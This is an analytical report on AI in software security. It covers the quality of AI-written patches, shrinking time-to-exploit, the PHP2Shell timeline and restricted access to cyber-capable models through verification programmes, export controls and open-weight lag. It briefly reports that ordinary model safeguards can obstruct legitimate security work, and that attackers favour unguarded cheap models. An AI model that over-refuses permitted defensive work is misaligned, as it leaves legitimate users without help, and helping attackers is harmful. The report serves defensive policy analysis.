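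When the instructions contained correct information, 31% of the patches were clean, compared with 15% when the information was wrong. More than a third of the successful patches were fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place.

### Objections to the FLAWED study

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet averaged two grades for each patch, one from the model that wrote it and one from the other model. Both models could still misjudge the same patch.

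The security company Trail of Bits objected to the test conditions. Some instructions specified the wrong fix or prohibited the agents from running tests, and the models used only their default reasoning settings. Wheeler (2026) reports in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* that Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack supplied with the flaw. The company accepted that blocking one attack is not a full repair.

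Trail of Bits criticised the FLAWED paper but had a stake in the dispute, because the paper criticised patches from Patch the Planet, a repair initiative in which Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner. Hussain (2026), who used to work for Trail of Bits, added in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the FLAWED paper contained arithmetic errors and overlooked important earlier research.

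Even with correct information, the clean-fix rate rose only to 31%, so the objection about wrong information has limited force. The other restrictions may matter more, and 1Password now acknowledges that its choices may have limited what the agents could do.

The study also didn't compare the models with human programmers. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that in the two cases where the paper lets readers check human repairs, the first human fix was also defective. Two cases are too few to estimate a human failure rate, but Shen and colleagues also found that patches developers label as security fixes don't always remove the cause. The 26% figure therefore shows that the models often failed at difficult repairs, but it doesn't show that they were worse than human programmers.

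### Stronger results from other tests

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The team, which finished among the top three in DARPA's contest, tested ten combinations of agents and models on the 63 flaws planted for the final. Each agent had up to three attempts and saw the error messages after a failure. The researchers then read all 630 patches. The best agents fixed about 45 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for an agent from 2025.

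Shen and colleagues designed PatchBench, a harder test, after finding that about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' original ones, which suggested that the models had memorised them. They therefore moved 213 old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. They also chose flaws whose cause was outside the functions listed in the crash report. The best of 11 agents fixed 59% of the flaws, and 67 were not fixed by any agent. Increasing the agents' budgets up to fivefold made little difference.

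Researchers at Northwestern University obtained a similar result with 112 flaws from 84 projects. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newest Claude model the researchers tested stopped the crash in about 90% of cases, but its patches passed the maintainers' own tests in only 61%. Instructions mattered here too, as telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

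| Test | Flaws | Stopped the known crash or attack | Fixed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, average | 6 | 86% | 26% |
| Shen and colleagues, best agent | 213 | 97% | 59% |
| Northwestern University, newest model | 112 | 90% | 61% |
| Team Atlanta, best agents | 63 | about 89% | 71% |

(The 86% is Trail of Bits' figure for about half of 1Password's patches. The 89% follows from Team Atlanta's finding that about a fifth of the best agents' patches were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check.)

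The results in the last column differ partly because the tests used different methods. 1Password chose complicated repairs and averaged the results over good and bad instructions, while Team Atlanta chose a broad range of flaws and the table shows its best agents. None of the tests included later models such as Claude Opus 5.5, and repair improved noticeably between 2025 and early 2026, so current agents would probably do better.

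In every test, however, agents stopped the known crash much more often than they repaired the flaw. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. One part of the program prepared data incorrectly, which made another part crash. The developers corrected the preparation, but the agent only added a check where the crash occurred, so similar operations could still crash and the program could silently produce wrong results. A maintainer who tested the patch only with the original crash would have thought it worked.

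### How much work an AI-written patch saves

Someone therefore has to review the patch. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a person who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a correct one. If so, AI saves little time on the hardest repairs and may waste some, because most of the patches it offers will be wrong.

Simpler flaws are more promising. Wheeler notes that many repairs involve only one line or a few neighbouring lines, which an expert can check quickly. Adding the missing comparison to the door program is one such repair. Using several agents may also help. When Team Atlanta had a model choose among patches from different agents, the chosen patches were generally at least as good as the best single agent's, and three agents were usually enough.

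A stranger's AI-written patch saves a maintainer time only if the stranger has already done some of the review, as Microsoft's researchers did in the MDASH pilot. In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026), who works on the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, describes receiving three AI-written solutions to the same problem in one day. He could have given the problem to an agent himself, and now had to find out whether anyone had checked the results. He was not writing about security fixes, but the same applies to them.

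### Who pays for maintainers' work

Much of the new money pays for finding and confirming flaws, and it goes to Anthropic's outside firms, Microsoft's MDASH researchers and people who claim bug bounties. The maintainers who repair the flaws often receive nothing. Resilient Cyber cites a survey by Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers on behalf of businesses, in which 60% of maintainers were unpaid and 60% had quit or thought about quitting. Of the unpaid maintainers, 61% worked alone.

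Businesses depend heavily on this unpaid work. In Black Duck's audits, 97% of commercial codebases contained open-source components. But a company that pays to repair a component also protects competitors who paid nothing, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, the fund that supported the six MDASH projects is adding $5.5 million in funding and Azure credits to provide training and expertise. The credits pay for Microsoft's cloud services, so they can't replace a salary. Resilient Cyber mentions an estimate of 1.4 million open-source maintainers. Split among them, $5.5 million would be less than $4 each, so the fund can help only selected projects. Anthropic is supporting an effort by Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers sort and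 process bug reports.

More money would not immediately remove the delay. A volunteer with another job may not have time for more work, even if it is paid, and a newcomer needs time to learn a project well enough to change it safely. Paying outside specialists to confirm flaws and prepare fixes can help sooner, but a maintainer still has to approve each patch and publish the release.

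## How automation can shorten the time defenders have

Suppose a software vendor releases a patch on a Monday for a flaw that lets people log in with expired tokens. On Thursday an attacker who has read the security notice uses an expired token to enter a customer's network, then spends the night working through it to reach a sensitive server. The customer could have kept the attacker out by installing the patch on Wednesday. Access controls inside the network would only have slowed the attacker, giving the security team more time to respond.

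### Two clocks

Most figures about the speed of attacks measure one of two intervals. The first runs from the discovery of a flaw, or the release of its fix, to the first time someone uses the flaw. It is called time-to-exploit when it starts with the fix. The second runs from an intruder's first entry into a network to their control of it.

The FBI's figure of less than three hours for some ARTEX intrusions belongs mainly to the second clock, but it also includes the break-in because the count starts when the attacker picks a target. The two to three minutes in the Zealot experiment, from initial access to copying the data, also belong to the second clock. Neither figure is evidence of how soon attackers use a new flaw.

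Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* gives an industry average of 55 days to install a patch. This should be compared with time-to-exploit, which also starts when the fix comes out. Comparing it with the FBI's three hours would be misleading, because companies have usually had weeks to install a fix before an attacker targets them.

### An average of minus seven days

In July 2026 Czarniak quoted a mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days from *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Mandiant. A flaw's time-to-exploit is negative if attackers used the flaw before the vendor released a fix, and a few large negative values can make the mean negative.

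Suppose attackers used two of five flaws 60 and 10 days before the fix, and the other three 5, 10 and 20 days after it. The mean time from fix to attack is minus seven days, even though attackers used most of the flaws only after a fix existed. The median, or middle value, is plus five. The mean alone therefore can't establish that attackers often use flaws a week before a patch exists, as Czarniak infers from it, though this may be true.

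The average also leaves out flaws with no known attacks, which are most flaws. A company therefore shouldn't expect each patch to arrive a week after an attack.

The figure doesn't show that AI is the cause either. Time-to-exploit can also fall without AI if attackers buy or save up more zero-days, vendors take longer to release fixes, or investigators get better at tracing the earliest attacks. An agent that studies patches could cut the interval from 20 days to an hour, but not below zero, because there is no patch to study before the release.

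For the average to fall below zero, attackers have to learn about flaws some other way. AI could help them find flaws, but Google's first case linking AI to a criminal zero-day exploit dates from May 2026, and the average probably covers 2025, as Czarniak's other figures from Mandiant's investigations do.

### Ten minutes after a public fix

Attackers can sometimes study a fix for open-source software before its official release, because developers often discuss and correct the code in public. Users may then wait days or weeks for a version they can install.

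Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described such a case in August 2026. It involved a fix for cohttp, an OCaml library that handles web requests. Discussing a patch normally takes a few days, and he considered a release within a week or two reasonable. But his website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw "within about ten minutes" of the fix becoming public, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code for changes.

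The ten minutes belong to the first clock, but they end with a probe rather than a break-in. They also come from one website, and scanners send similar requests all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy presumably knows his site's normal traffic, which makes his account more believable. Even so, the probes don't prove that an AI agent had read the fix.

Madhavapeddy (2026) also claimed more broadly that agents can now produce exploits from just the rumour of a bug. This would undermine embargoes, in which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps the details secret until an agreed date. Even if the fix stays secret, word can get out that a particular library has a serious problem. A human expert might need weeks to find the problem from that hint and might not bother. An agent's operator, knowing there is something to find, can have the agent search the library repeatedly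 at little cost.

Anthropic's test with 21 logic bugs gives this idea some support, because the model found far more of them once it knew which rule the code was supposed to obey. But the rule is a much better hint than a rumour, so the test doesn't show that a rumour is enough. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy says projects should respond by patching and releasing faster.

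There is better evidence that a published fix is enough to build an exploit from. On 17 July 2026 the developers of WordPress released a fix for two flaws that together let an outsider take over a site without logging in. Researchers worked out the problem from the changed lines of code and had exploits within hours. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reports that people credited AI tools for this speed. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) confirmed that attackers were using the flaw by 20 July, so the time-to-exploit was at most three days.

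### Fixes that are missing from releases

WordPress users could at least install the fix on the day it became public. Sometimes developers fix a flaw in the code for a project's next version but forget to copy the fix into the version people are using. Anyone who reads the project's change history can then see the flaw, while even users who have installed every update are still vulnerable.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the cloud security company Orca Security, calls these cases backport gaps. He told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that he had found them in many well-known projects and that his scans were producing thousands of results. The most serious were easy to find because the developers' notes on the change included a security advisory number.

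Nisimi thinks the maintainers usually know they are fixing a vulnerability. They have to copy the fix to other versions by hand, since only they know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Some projects have a label that marks a fix for copying, but nobody uses it or the automation behind it fails.

The thousands of results are probably best read as candidate findings, since an old version may lack a fix because it never contained the flaw. But Nisimi's method only requires comparing two public copies of the code, so an attacker's agent could do the same without discovering a new flaw.

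Fixes can also get stuck before they reach customers. UMIACS's *UMD Study Finds Critical Cloud Security Patches Often Never Reach Their Destination* (2026) describes research by the University of Maryland and Google on cloud software. Companies often assemble this software from packages that other organisations have built, and the researchers found that critical updates often get stuck somewhere in this chain. The customer at the end of it may wait months for an update to install.

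### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The most closely watched recent case is the pair of critical PHP flaws, called PHP2Shell in news reports, that developers fixed on 21 October. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

The important dates come from several sources. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) covers the discovery and repair, and Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from Wiz, which had independently found one of the flaws. The attack dates come from companies that monitor the internet. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, cites Amazon for the first attempted attacks, and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records attacks on the company's decoy servers.

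| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the underlying problem |
| 24 August | Wiz reports its findings |
| 12 October | PHP reserves the CVE numbers |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first attempts to use the flaws |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |
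| 28 October | GreyNoise records the first successful attack on a decoy |

The time-to-exploit is minus four days if an attempt counts as use, and plus seven days in GreyNoise's data if only a success counts. Successful attacks elsewhere may have come earlier, because on the same day *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. Five days before that, dozens of experts had told Greig that they knew of no successful attacks. The security company Sophos had reported one and then retracted it.

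The first attempt came 67 days after the reports on 11 August. An average that mixed these starting points and definitions would mean very little.

The accounts also differ on the timing of the repair. In Wiz's timeline, PHP acknowledged the company's reports and began developing a coordinated fix on 21 September. The PHP Foundation says the problem had been its security staff's top priority since 11 August. Both could be right if PHP was already working on the shared cause when it replied to Wiz.

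The people behind the attempts on 17 October knew about the flaws three days before the CVE numbers leaked, but how they knew can't be determined from the dates. They might have found the flaws themselves, with or without AI, or heard about them from someone involved in the disclosure. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, large-scale activity began only shortly after the release, which suggests that publicity mattered more than early knowledge for most attackers.

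AI helped the defenders. PHP's developers had suspected since 2024 that the problem might be exploitable, but they knew of no practical attack. Each fix risked breaking other software or creating a new way to crash PHP, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The reports in August, including Wiz's, which relied on Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed how serious the problem was and ended the argument about whether a fix could wait.

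### How much exposure a shorter warning adds

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what defenders lose when attacks start sooner. Suppose that *t* days after the release of a fix, the share of machines still without it is

e^(−t/τ)

where τ (the Greek letter tau) is the average number of days owners take to install it. If τ is 30, about 37% of machines are still unpatched after 30 days and 14% after 60.

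Attacks begin on day T and continue from then on. The exposure is the average number of days a machine spends unpatched while attacks are under way. To get it, add up the unpatched share for every day from T onwards:

exposure per machine = ∫ from T to ∞ of e^(−t/τ) dt = τe^(−T/τ)

If attacks begin before the fix exists, every machine is also exposed for the days between the first attack and the fix, so the total is τ plus that number of days.

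| Average time to install (τ) | Attacks begin 14 days after the fix | On the day of the fix | 7 days before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18.8 | 30 | 37 |
| 15 days | 5.9 | 15 | 22 |

With τ at 30 days, losing the two weeks' warning raises the exposure from 18.8 to 30 machine-days, an increase of about 60%. Halving τ to 15 days then cuts the exposure to 15 machine-days. Owners who install fixes twice as fast are therefore less exposed than they were originally, even without the warning.

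In the last column, seven days of exposure remain however quickly owners install the fix. Slow owners lose relatively little when attackers speed up, because most of their exposure comes after the first two weeks anyway. If τ is 55 days, matching Unit 42's industry average, losing the two weeks raises the exposure from 42.6 to 55 days, or by 29%.

The formula fits the first day of the PHP case fairly well. Greig reports that on 22 October the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services running affected versions and about 1 million running fixed ones. About 2% therefore had the fix after one day, compared with the 3% the formula gives for a τ of 30.

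The formula fits much less well after several years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, became public in December 2021, so the formula would predict practically no vulnerable machines by now. Yet Orca Security found that 46.20% of organisations were still exposed. *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps* (Williams, 2026) gives the sample as 1,079 organisations. A large company may count as exposed because of one forgotten machine, but the formula doesn't account for machines that nobody ever patches, so real exposure is likely to last much longer than the table suggests.

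### What can make installation faster

Owners can shorten τ without writing any code. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that when the PHP fixes came out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell that it had installed. With an up-to-date list of the software on each machine, they would already have known whether they ran PHP.

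The vendor can sometimes install the update itself. In July the WordPress security team started automatic updates on vulnerable sites, according to Wordfence's *PSA* (2026), which still advised owners to check that the update had worked. For the door company, the equivalent would be badge readers that fetch the new program overnight.

Installing updates faster also carries a risk, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a popular library, and whoever installs the new version first gets that code. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that 50% of organisations were using third-party libraries within a day of release, and warns that this can make an application less secure overall. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice the malicious code. A sensible rule would probably be to delay routine updates but install urgent security fixes at once, if the owner can tell them apart.

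A fast fix may also be incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws in November, and that one of the patches completed an October fix. Owners who had updated promptly in October had to update again.

### From faster discovery to more intrusions

An exposed machine is an opportunity for an attacker, but most opportunities don't end in a break-in. The argument that faster discovery will lead to more intrusions depends on four premises:

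1. Agents let attackers find flaws sooner, or work out sooner what a new patch has fixed.
2. Attackers can use those flaws before most owners have installed a fix.
3. The flaws let attackers into systems that they couldn't have entered by another route.
4. The exploits get past other protections and lead to serious harm.

The evidence for the first premise is good for flaws that have a patch. Google's investigators found that exploit_agent had turned patches into attacks, and researchers did the same with WordPress within hours. The evidence is much weaker for flaws without a patch, because few documented attacks involve a zero-day that AI helped to find.

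#### Defenders search too

Automated search can also help defenders, because attackers can't use a flaw that has already been found and removed. Unit 42 built an agent system called NOVA that searched 3,915 open-source projects in two months and reported 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities. Only 85 matched flaws in public sources, and most of those became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, which gave defenders a head start.

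Unit 42 infers from the 85 matches that many organisations are now searching the same software, and that attackers probably are too. But 85 is only 0.6% of the total. The share may be low because other searchers had found many of the same flaws and were still keeping them confidential, or because two searches of a large body of code rarely turn up the same flaws. In that second case, defenders could remove thousands of vulnerabilities and still leave most of those an attacker would find.

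Unit 42's comparison of models points towards the second explanation. Across 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 vulnerabilities, 185 of which no other model found. A defender using one model could therefore miss many of the flaws that an attacker using another would find. In the PHP case, by contrast, Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the same underlying problem within about two weeks, probably because experts were concentrating on a small and very important part of the code. Such code is likely to benefit most from defensive searches.

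Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if the fix arrives in time, which is uncertain because maintainers have limited capacity. Attackers can also learn from every fix where the flaw was. A defender who finds an obscure flaw and publishes a patch that few people install may therefore increase the danger for a while. Leaving the flaw unpatched is also risky, because someone else may find it, and this becomes more likely as searching gets easier.

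#### Attackers often need no new flaw

The third premise is doubtful for many victims. An attacker who can still get into a company through stolen passwords, insecure settings or an old flaw such as Log4Shell gains little from a flaw that has just become public.

In Czarniak's account of Mandiant's investigations, exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way into a network. Once inside, however, intruders consistently relied on missing basic protections and unpatched devices at the network's edge to strengthen their position. New flaws may therefore help attackers get in much more than they help them afterward.

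The objection is also weaker for well-run organisations. More than half of the organisations in Orca Security's sample were not exposed to Log4Shell, and a company that has fixed its old vulnerabilities may be open to attack only in the days after a new one appears. If those days become more dangerous, attackers could break into companies that used to be too much trouble. Faster discovery might then have more effect on who gets attacked than on the total number of intrusions.

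#### Other protections can stop an exploit

The fourth premise is hard to defend as a general rule, because an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail on a properly configured server. Most attempts against PHP encountered a standard protection that places a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory. By 28 October GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts against its decoys and only two successes, both from the same source. The protection doesn't explain all the failures, because many attackers used exploits that didn't work anywhere.

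Such a protection may only delay attackers. VulnCheck's researchers bypassed it within days, though they said this was far from easy. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert at Expel, told Greig that scans were already under way across the internet, so several attackers probably had lists of vulnerable servers ready for when a reliable exploit appeared. The delay helped owners who used it to install the fix, but the others may just have been attacked later.

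A filter on the network can also block an attack before it reaches the vulnerable program. Unit 42 says Palo Alto Networks can deliver such filters within hours, and sometimes before a patch exists. That could reduce the seven days of exposure that installing patches faster can't. However, the filters work only for flaws the company knows about, and the claim comes from the company that sells them.

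Once intruders are inside a network, defenders can still slow them down. Czarniak recommends dividing the network into separate zones and letting software isolate a compromised machine automatically. AI can help staff decide what to do, but he thinks isolation should follow fixed rules that staff have already tested. A mistaken rule might cut off a healthy server for an hour, but many companies would probably accept that risk if an intruder needs only three hours to gain administrator-level access.

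## Whether restricting the most capable models protects defenders

Owners can gain time by installing fixes sooner, and AI companies can try to give them more by letting defenders use the best models before attackers can. The argument for doing this depends on four claims: the restricted models are much better at finding and exploiting flaws, attackers can't obtain equivalent ones, defenders use the extra time, and that time is long enough for repairs. If defenders wasted the time or had too little of it, restricting a model would only postpone the attacks.

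### Project Glasswing as an access scheme

Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, was the first large attempt to protect defenders by restricting access to a model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it on their own code and on open-source projects. Once Anthropic's free credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

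Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June. Each had to meet strict security requirements, according to the same report. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people they serve makes sense if only a few organisations can have the model, but a small project then benefits only if Anthropic or a partner decides to search its code.

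### From a restricted model to restricted uses

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic announced the two models, it said Fable 5's safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. The company had said all along that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, but outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards improved in those 18 days.

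The current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November and share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's announcement, anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic has therefore moved from restricting a model to restricting some of its uses. A programmer at the door company can ask a public model to review the code and add the missing expiry check, but a penetration tester who wants an exploit for the same flaw may need Anthropic's approval.

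### Why companies check who is asking

A developer confirming a bug report, a penetration tester under contract and an attacker could all use the same words to ask a model to prove that an expired credential still grants access.

According to Cycode, a security company that has joined Anthropic's verification programme, Anthropic blocks uses with little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It also blocks some risky work that has clear defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but can lift that block for people it has verified.

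OpenAI similarly argues that cyber tools serve both attack and defence, so access should depend on who is using them, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automatic identity checks for individuals and a limited group of partners. In April OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software without its source code. That analysis would help someone examining a badge reader's firmware.

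OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that ordinary safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work while the company adjusts them. Verification is partly a remedy for this, because it lets a company keep strict safeguards for the public without losing all its security customers.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, which existing Glasswing members have been joining at the highest level since October.

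| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
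| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation's in-house red team must also show evidence of its work and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier. Even approved users are not allowed to carry out denial-of-service attacks, extortion or mass destruction of data.

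Approved employees can still misuse the access, so Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to check for misuse. Approved accounts are also worth stealing, and attackers already steal the keys that companies use to pay for AI models. Defense Access now allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will not allow such keys at all.

### The US government's intervention in June

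In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models before release. Lawfare reports that technology leaders had objected to an earlier draft, and that the final version shortened the access period from the original 90 days. One worry was that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice.

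On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and the Brennan Center describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic presumably could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The models returned on 1 July.

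Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", though it noted that Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

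OpenAI's limited release, like Glasswing, let some trusted organisations use the model while others waited. But withdrawing Fable 5 took it away from everyone who had begun to use it for defence, so the 19 days gave those users no head start.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, described the government's arrangements as a de facto licensing system. The administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether a company could share a covered model with another country's government. The last question matters to defenders abroad, whose hospitals and power grids run much of the same software.

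Organisations with quite different politics had reached similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued in June that companies needed approval in practice. Both based their judgements on the government's actions, because neither the public nor most researchers could read the rules.

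### Whether the restricted models are much better

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of earlier models at carrying out complete attacks. Anthropic's May update says it was the first model to finish both of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing multistep attacks. In its June review, Epoch AI agreed that the model was ahead at exploiting vulnerabilities but was much less certain about finding them.

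Finding vulnerabilities matters more for defenders. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often at lower cost. Anthropic agrees that generally available models can find many vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. An organisation that has never searched its code would therefore gain a lot from any good model, while one that has already used several might need Mythos to find more.

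Mythos Preview's lead over other companies' models was also smaller than the restrictions might suggest. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, it scores 165, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, scores 162. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, who warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. By this measure, the model Anthropic was selling to the public in the autumn, Opus 5.5, was more capable than the one it had reserved for partners in April, although Opus 5.5's safeguards keep the public from using all of that ability.

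### How soon attackers can download an equivalent

An AI company can refuse customers, watch for misuse and close accounts only while people have to use its model through the company. People can run their own copies of an open-weight model, and the developer can't take those copies back. Restricting the most capable models therefore gives defenders a head start that lasts, at most, until comparable open-weight models are released.

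AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. It also had them attack simulated networks, one of which required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. In 2025 the lag had usually been six to ten months.

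The US government's testing centre, CAISI, called the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. That gap is consistent with a lag of a few months, because closed models improved a great deal that spring.

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared it with closed models on Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, so Barry put the lag at six to seven months. That figure appears to count back from October, when Epoch AI published it. The lag is closer to five months if counted from the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, which better measures how long defenders had before attackers could download a similar model.

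Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this model also did about as well as Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges with stronger protections. Neither model completed the hardest range. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

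| Published | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, and Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026, and GPT-5.5, April 2026 | About 5 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |

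Open-weight models may lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in other work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models in general ability. But the cybersecurity and general-ability tests use different methods, which could explain part of the difference.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (September 2026), reports that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a reason to stress the danger of its rival's model, but the independent scores broadly support the report. The claim that attackers can't obtain an equivalent model was therefore true of Mythos Preview for about five months after April, but it no longer is. It may still be true of the newest closed models.

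### Which models attackers choose

Attackers sometimes choose a model that isn't the best they can get. In its November notice on ARTEX, the penetration-testing tool that criminals and spies have adopted, the FBI says Chinese models are the most common on the attackers' own systems. DeepSeek's Flash models dominate because they are cheap, reasonably capable and have no observable guardrails against this kind of work. ARTEX can also use Claude and GPT models.

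In AISI's July tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but it may be good enough for an attacker trying weak passwords and old flaws on thousands of organisations.

This is evidence that restricting Mythos did little to prevent ordinary intrusions. Restrictions on closed models may still have some effect, since attackers may have turned to DeepSeek partly because other companies refused their requests or closed their accounts. The FBI's finding also covers only systems that investigators could examine, and a spy agency looking for zero-days might care much more about quality than price.

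### Whether five months is enough for repairs

Glasswing's partners had used their time to find more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities by late May, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Repairs increased too. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

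Open-source maintainers were in a worse position. By November, seven months after Glasswing began, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported. GLM-5.3 had been available to download for two months by then.

Even a prompt patch leaves some machines exposed. Suppose owners take an average of 55 days to install a fix, as Unit 42 estimates, and the share of machines without it falls along the same curve as before. If a fix comes out at the start of a five-month interval, about 7% of machines will still lack it at the end. If the maintainer needs the first 90 days to write the fix, about a third will. Five months would rarely be enough for badge readers and routers, whose makers may take a year or more to pass on a library's fix.

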